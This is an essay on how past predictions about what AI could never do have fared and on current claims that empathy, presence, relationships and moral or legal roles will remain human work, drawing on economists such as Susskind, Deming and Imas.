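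Often the critic has not set a clear standard. Brooks described explaining an AI method to a group from industry in the 1980s. Their technical leader, who was new to the subject, eventually exclaimed, "But that's not intelligence!" He objected that Brooks was just writing a program to solve the problem. The man had probably never asked himself what would count as intelligence until he saw how the method worked.

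Dropping a test can also be right. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed that anyone who understood great chess playing would understand the core of human intellect. Chess programs then became excellent at chess and useless at everything else, which showed that the researchers had been wrong about the test. Critics can fairly say that passing a test meant less than everyone expected, as long as they also admit they said no machine would pass it.

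### Sceptics who were right and optimists who were early

Sceptics have been much more accurate when they said "not soon" than "never". In 1954 a team from Georgetown University and IBM predicted that translation programs would be perfect within three to five years. In 1966 an official American committee found that no program could translate general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". The government then cancelled its funding for such projects. Good machine translation took roughly another half-century.

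Shannon wrote in 1963 that he expected nothing spectacular from simulated nerve networks for a decade or two, unless neurophysiology made a breakthrough. Brooks was still warning in 1988 that neural networks couldn't be expected to solve the world's problems. Dreyfus correctly predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade, largely for the right reasons, such as the ambiguity of human language. About a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) was still right to list conversational companions among the technologies that had proved much harder than many people expected.

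Optimists were often right about what computers would do but badly wrong about when. Herbert Simon said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty. In 1962 the engineer Bernard Widrow described a computer that people would teach with examples in their own language instead of programming it. He planned for its next version to have about 1,500 adjustable numbers. In 2025 Brooks thought Widrow had the right idea but no good grounds for the forecast, because achieving it took decades of research and more than a billion times as many adjustable numbers.

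The experts as a group were more cautious than these quotations suggest. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 42% thought computers with adult human intelligence were more than fifty years away, and only 27% expected them within twenty years.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known optimist, and his record is mixed. Armstrong and colleagues divided the predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book into 172 statements and had nine volunteers judge them, allowing two extra years. Of their 531 judgements, 27% were "true" and another 15% "weakly true". That is a respectable score for such specific predictions, but it is much lower than the 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147 he received in assessments he commissioned himself.

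In 2014 Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 computers would have all human intellectual and emotional abilities, including the ability "to be funny, to be romantic, to be loving, to be sexy". The Wire Science listed this among AI's "failed goals" years before the deadline. It also accused him of moving the goalposts by talking more about 2045. But 2045 is his date for a different event, the "singularity", when he expects people to merge with far more intelligent machines. With three years left until 2029, LLMs can already write funny short jokes, and many users have had romances with chatbots. People will probably still disagree in 2029 about whether computers can be loving, because no test can settle whether a machine loves anyone.

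### How much should the record move a forecaster?

The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke had a law about distinguished but elderly scientists: "When he states that something is impossible, he is very probably wrong." A rule named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace turns "very probably" into a number. Suppose a forecaster begins by treating every possible failure rate for such claims, from 0% to 100%, as equally likely. She then sees *n* claims, all of which fail. A failure rate of *p* would produce that result with probability *p*ⁿ, so she gives each rate a weight of *p*ⁿ and takes the average:

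∫₀¹ *p*ⁿ⁺¹ d*p* ÷ ∫₀¹ *p*ⁿ d*p* = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

With no record, the chance that the next claim fails is 50%. After eight failures in a row, it is 90%.

But not all eight claims in the table failed. If *f* claims out of *n* fail, the rule gives (*f* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so six failures out of eight give 70%.

Even if all eight claims had failed, the failures would not be independent. The claims failed mainly because of the arrival of LLMs. Counting them as a single failure gives 2/3, or 67%. This is slightly too strict, because JAPE's riddles amused children in the 1990s and Woebot reduced depression in 2017, and both programs used hand-written rules. Counting three separate causes would give 80%.

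A shared cause also limits which new claims the figure applies to. The claim that no machine will ever write a good wedding speech will probably fail for the same reason. The success of LLMs is much weaker evidence against the claim that no machine will ever comfort a dying patient by holding their hand.

Even 67% is too high if people chose the examples because they had failed. If 60 of 200 claims fail and 140 hold, and writers retell half of the failures but only one in twenty of the claims that held, a reader will see 30 claims that failed and 7 that held. The reader will conclude that 81% of such claims fail, when the true figure is 30%. If a collector accepted only failures, eight failures would turn up whether the true rate was 10% or 90%, so they should not move the forecaster from 50%. The claims in the table were not selected quite this strictly, since Turkle's did not fail, but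 they are famous partly because of what happened later.

Claims that computers will "never" do something make the problem worse, because they can be refuted but not confirmed. Anyone who counts only the settled claims will therefore find that all of them were wrong, even if most of the unsettled ones are true.

Claims with dates can prove right or wrong, so they make a fairer sample if someone collects them before checking the results. They also show that cautious predictions can keep coming true for decades. Someone who bet every year from 1950 that no machine would pass a three-player Turing test that year would probably have won 75 times in a row. By Laplace's rule, their chance of winning again in 2025 was 76/77, or about 99%, but that was the year Jones and Bergen first reported that a machine had passed.

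## Present claims that some skills will stay human

Few people now claim that a machine can't write a consoling letter or a short joke. Present claims are more often about physical presence, knowing someone for years, judgment, or customers' preference for a person. Asterisk's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* describes an "emerging consensus" that relationships will be what people have left when machines can do everything else. Some who share this view expect machines to go on lacking an ability, while others expect customers or voters to insist on a human however able machines become.

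### The EPOCH list

Loaiza and Rigobon (2025), two researchers at MIT's business school, make the boldest claim about ability. In *The Limits of AI in Financial Services*, they list the capabilities they say AI will "never be able to substitute": empathy, presence, opinion, creativity and hope, or EPOCH. Each term covers related abilities, such as networking under presence, ethical judgment under opinion, and leadership under hope.

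They base this claim on the view that every modern AI model, including an LLM, is a universal approximator, which combines many simple functions to imitate a complicated pattern in data. They argue that such a model struggles when it has few examples or must go far beyond the ones it has, when several outcomes are acceptable, when the goal is a relationship rather than an answer, and when people act on beliefs that the data contradict.

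In one example, Loaiza and Rigobon compare two applicants to MIT. The first has a grade average of 4.2, had a private education and went to summer camps at Harvard. The second has an average of 4.1, a mother with two jobs and a weekend job of his own. They say that AI can't judge which is more talented, because it was trained on too few people like the second. That is a fair objection to a model trained only on admissions records. But an LLM can read both life stories and has learned from a great deal of writing about hardship and talent, so it depends much less on data about earlier applicants.

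MIT Sloan's *These human capabilities complement AI’s shortcomings* also counts humour among the abilities that remain "uniquely human", although raters had by then found ChatGPT's jokes funnier than those of ordinary people. The article reports that Loaiza and Rigobon grouped nearly 19,000 work tasks into 750 clusters and scored each for its use of EPOCH capabilities. Between 2016 and 2024, American employment grew in work that relied on these capabilities, and hope was the one most strongly linked to the growth. But ChatGPT was released only in November 2022, so employers could not have replaced anyone with it for most of that period.

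*The EPOCH of AI* (Rigobon, 2026) lists the technical limits alongside machine-learning methods that address part of each problem. Alignment training helps with cases that have several acceptable outcomes, but people have to impose it from outside. Simulations with several interacting agents help with relationships, though most solutions still need human input. The claim that computers will never solve a problem is hard to defend if engineers can already solve part of it.

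### An AI rates itself

The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* makes a more modest claim, that empathy and active listening "currently show no substitution potential" by AI. For the report, the job site Indeed had GPT-4o rate its own capacity to replace a person at more than 2,800 skills. The model put no skill in the highest of five categories and 69% in the lowest two.

According to Indeed Hiring Lab (2025), GPT-4o scored skills on its knowledge of them, its ability to solve problems with them, and whether they required physical presence. The physical presence criterion may have lowered the score for empathy, though volunteers on crisis lines listen to people without being in the room.

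A model's description of its own abilities is also poor evidence of what it can do. GPT-4o was trained on decades of writing in which people say that computers lack empathy, so its answer may just repeat that claim. People are poor judges of their own empathy too, as Kumar and colleagues' coaching experiment showed.

### Knowing one person well

Deming concedes more to machines, accepting that AI reads emotions in faces better than people do. But he says that people have to build the deep context of a relationship with one person at a time. Old friends share a history, private jokes and a sense of which subjects to avoid, and knowing this about one friend helps little with the next. In his view, a chatbot that remembers past conversations still doesn't understand someone the way a friend does.

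He thinks people are better at this because they can learn from very little information. A group of ten people contains 45 pairs. If each pair either has a tie or does not, the group could have any of 2⁴⁵ structures, about 35 trillion. Yet people get to know a new office fairly quickly. In an experiment by Isaac Davis and colleagues (2026), people watched six to eight short interactions among five characters and worked out who had authority, who were friends and who mentored whom.

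The 35 trillion figure is less impressive than it sounds, since chess has vastly more possible positions and computers play it better than anyone. "One at a time" also limits people more than software. A person has time for only so many close relationships, but a company could run a separate AI companion for each of a million users, and each companion could spend a year learning about its user. The claim depends on whether a model can get to know a particular person from a year of conversation.

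The evidence suggests that people get to know someone better than LLMs do, but it is old. Deming cites games in which people became better at predicting a player as they watched more rounds, while LLMs did not improve. People also expected a player who had been greedy in one game to be greedy in the next, but LLMs did not. Deming says he could find no recent research like this on models as new as GPT-5. Newer products, such as the therapy program Kai, remember earlier conversations. Students rated Kai about as warm as others rated their psychologists, but a program can seem warm without knowing someone well.

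### In the same room

Frey and Osborne (2023), in *Jobs will be automated, but not because of the latest Generative AI*, wrote that in-person interactions "cannot be replicated by machines" and will become more valuable as algorithms take over more online contact. If GPT-4 writes everybody's love letters, a good letter is little evidence of what the sender is like, so the date itself matters more. In a longer essay that year, they made a similar case for long relationships. When the pandemic forced venture capital investors to work remotely, the investors relied more on partners they already knew. Frey and Osborne also doubted that companies would soon trust their most important customers to an AI "that regularly hallucinates", or makes things up.

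Their argument combines several advantages of being physically present. A nurse in the room can lift a patient, notice that something is wrong, and be a fellow human being who came to visit. Machines are furthest behind at lifting, and in 2025 McKinsey's analysts still considered much of this physical work beyond any existing machine. But "LLMs don't have bodies" will stop being a good reason once an LLM can control a capable robot.

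To notice that something is wrong, a machine needs a camera and a microphone more than a body, and AI has already moved beyond typed chat. *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) lists job interviews, customer support and debt collection among the tasks that firms now give to AI. Paro, a robotic seal from 2004, has also comforted people with dementia in person for years, although it doesn't look human or speak.

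If a patient wants a visit from a person who has chosen to come, even a perfect robot could not provide it.

### Susskind's alternative

The economist Daniel Susskind thinks it is a mistake to look for a fixed line between what machines can and cannot do. Economists have drawn the line at routine tasks and at social intelligence, and machines have crossed it. He instead supposes that machines will one day do every economically useful task more productively than people, and asks what paid work would be left.

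He first separates the outcome of a task from the process. Most people who pay an accountant want a correct tax return, and many now get one from a website without missing the accountant's personal touch. Professionals who say that their work is safe because it takes empathy may be confusing the way they have always worked with what the customer wants. But sometimes people want the process itself. A dying person may want someone to understand their suffering as well as to relieve it.

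Susskind finds three reasons why people might still have work: comparative advantage, a preference for a human process, and a moral belief that a human should do the task. He has doubts about all of them.

Having a comparative advantage at a task means giving up less than others would to do it. Susskind imagines that the footballer Lionel Messi is also the world's fastest knitter. Messi should still leave the knitting to others, because every hour he spent on it would be an hour away from football. Similarly, if an AI can write 100 reports or hold 10 counselling sessions in an hour, while a person can write one report or hold one session, the AI gives up ten reports for each session it holds. The person gives up only one, so the person should do the counselling and the AI should write the reports.

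Deming uses this reasoning to argue that even superintelligent AI won't end human work. But it doesn't guarantee a living wage, as Susskind points out. If clients don't mind who counsels them, a person can't charge more for a session than the AI costs. The highest possible hourly wage is therefore

*c* × *h*/*a*,

where *c* is the cost of running the AI for an hour, *h* is the number of sessions a person can hold in that time, and *a* is the number the AI can hold. If AI time is scarce and costs $200 an hour, the counsellor can earn up to $20. If it costs $1, the counsellor can earn 10 cents. Tom Cunningham, an economist at the AI evaluation group METR, disputes whether comparative advantage would protect anyone if AI were free and people could copy it without limit.

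Deming admits that nobody knows whether the work will pay. He is hopeful partly because some jobs require every step to succeed. Suppose a sale requires a machine to prepare an offer correctly and a person to win the customer's trust. If the machine succeeds 60% of the time, a salesperson who improves from 80% to 90% adds 6 sales per 100 attempts. If the machine succeeds 99% of the time, the same improvement adds almost 10. Automating most of a process can therefore make the remaining human step more valuable. He acknowledges that this could change if AI also becomes good at social interaction.

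### What people pay for

The University of Chicago economist Alex Imas bases a forecast on the second of Susskind's reasons, the preference for a human process. As AI makes most goods cheap, he expects people to spend more in what he calls the "relational sector", where human contact is part of what they are buying. *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists nurses, teachers, therapists, childcare workers and hospitality staff among the sector's workers, and says these fields already employ nearly 50 million Americans. Imas warns that the hopeful version of his forecast depends on the change being slow enough for workers to adapt.

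His opening example, printed in MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* (2026), is Starbucks. The company spent years automating its coffee-making and cutting staff, then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas. But it also brought back ceramic cups and comfortable seats, which may be why some customers stayed.

Imas also has experimental evidence. He and Kristof Madarasz found that people would pay about twice as much for the same product when they learned that a random group of others could not buy it. In later work with Graelin Mandel, he found that AI involvement in making a product greatly reduced this premium, because people assumed a machine could easily make more.

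Conlon and Schwardmann tested the preference for human work in a market with 1,025 participants.

1. People designed simple computer games by giving an AI coding agent three rounds of instructions, and could play the game between rounds.
2. An LLM designed games on its own. It sent the same agent a single instruction and couldn't test the result.
3. Buyers said how much of their own earnings, up to a dollar, they would pay to play a new game instead of the basic version it came from.
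4. Some buyers knew whether a person or an AI had designed each game, and others did not.

In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for people's. Professionals in creative industries also lost to the AI in a later study, although they had expected to win. Across the studies, the AI's lead was 6.8 cents when buyers didn't know who had designed the games and 6.0 cents when they did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

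This is good evidence against the idea that people will pay extra for anything made by a human. It is a weaker test of the relational sector, because players never met the designers. It doesn't necessarily contradict Imas's experiments either, since anyone can copy a computer game, whoever designed it.

For personal services, much of the evidence is what people say they want. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults who had used AI about tasks in nine areas of life. Participants were more willing to hand over travel and communication to AI than mental health, physical health or professional work. Those who feared that automating a task would make their lives less fulfilling wanted less automation. But communication is also social, so participants weren't trying to keep every social task for themselves.

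### Will people go on wanting people?

Chess is a good example of a lasting preference for watching humans. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. For a while, people hoped that a human and a computer playing together would remain better than a computer alone, but by 2017 programs were so strong that a human partner may have added nothing. Yet in 2022 chess was more popular than at any time since the 1972 world championship match. Spectators enjoy seeing what a human mind can do, which a stronger computer doesn't show them.

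Few jobs, however, depend on people enjoying watching a human do them. People go to the dentist for treatment, for example. Spectators' interest may also not be enough to keep players in the game. Lee Sedol, a champion of the board game Go, lost to a program in 2016 and later retired, saying that "there is an entity that cannot be defeated".

Susskind doubts that most people would insist on a human at any price. A parent who would pay $15 more for a human tutor will still switch to a machine once its better lessons or lower price are worth more than $15 to them. He thinks tastes could even reverse, and people could come to admire a piece of music because a machine wrote it.

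A survey by Simon Friis and James Riley suggests that many preferences do depend on quality and price. They asked 2,357 Americans about AI in 940 occupations. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, people supported automating 30% of the occupations with the AI available at the time. When asked to imagine AI that did the work better and more cheaply than humans, they supported automating 58%. Support therefore extended to at least two fifths of the occupations that people had not initially supported automating.

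People objected to automating the work of clergy, childcare workers and therapists, among others, however good the AI was. But they were answering about a hypothetical AI and may act differently with a real one. Someone can object to replacing therapists and still confide in ChatGPT, and many participants in Wenger and colleagues' experiments chose its empathy over a person's.

### When people say a human ought to do it

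People who would reject an AI priest even if it did the job better are making a moral claim. Susskind gives other examples, such as the view that a human should pass serious criminal sentences or make life-or-death medical decisions. Some people think only a human can be responsible for such a decision. Others think someone who judges a person should be human too.

Susskind thinks these limits are firm only if they don't depend on results. For example, someone might want human doctors because they can explain their decisions. That reason will disappear if machines learn to explain theirs better, and doctors pressed for an explanation often appeal to judgment or intuition. Someone who believes that only a human should sentence a human avoids this problem, but has to accept worse sentences if machines become better judges. Susskind expects that many people will find this harder to accept as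 the machines' advantage grows.

A law can keep machines out of a job even when most customers would choose them. Illinois's 2025 ban on AI therapy will apply until legislators change it, however good chatbots become. A claim that rests on law would therefore fail for a different reason than one that rests on customers' preferences or on the limits of machines.

| Claim | Failed argument it resembles | What would refute it |
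|---|---|---|
| Ability: AI can never replace the EPOCH capabilities | "No machine does this now" | A machine that does one of them well, as LLMs already do with short jokes |
| Ability: people are better at getting to know an individual (Deming) | "Evolution made social skill complex" | After the same six months with someone, a chatbot predicts their reactions as well as a new colleague does |
| Physical presence: machines can't replicate contact in person (Frey and Osborne) | "No machine does this now" | Patients cared for by a robot in the room do as well, and feel as well looked after, as those with a nurse |
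| Preference: customers will pay for human contact (Imas) | None, because it is a forecast about people | Customers who have tried both regularly choose the machine at the same price |
| Morality: a human ought to do this | None, unless it relies on machines performing badly | No performance test, though people may change their minds |
| Law: a human must do this | None | Repeal of the law |

### A visit from a hospice nurse

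Many jobs involve several of these limits at once. Consider a nurse who visits a man dying of cancer at home.

| Task | Main obstacle for a machine | Would better technology remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Changing his dose of morphine | Law, which usually requires a licensed prescriber | No, legislators would have to |
| Washing and turning him | Physical ability | Yes, if a robot could do it gently and safely |
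| Noticing that he is more frightened than last week | Knowing him well | Probably |
| Telling his daughter what to expect | Her preference, since a chatbot can already explain it | Perhaps, if she mainly wants clear information |
| Helping him decide whether to stop treatment | Morality, for those who think a person should share such a decision | No |
| Keeping him company when he is afraid | His wish for someone who can feel with him | No, if he wants another human being |

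These tasks aren't easy to divide among different workers. The nurse may notice the man's fear while washing him, and he may find it easier to talk while she is busy. Comparative advantage could still leave the company and conversation to people even if machines were better at everything on the list, but it would not guarantee them a decent wage.

A hospice now has to send a nurse to wash a patient, so he gets the nurse's company as part of the visit. If a robot did the washing, the hospice would have to decide whether to pay someone just to sit with him. Even a very strong preference for human company might not create a job, because the person he most wants beside him may be his daughter.
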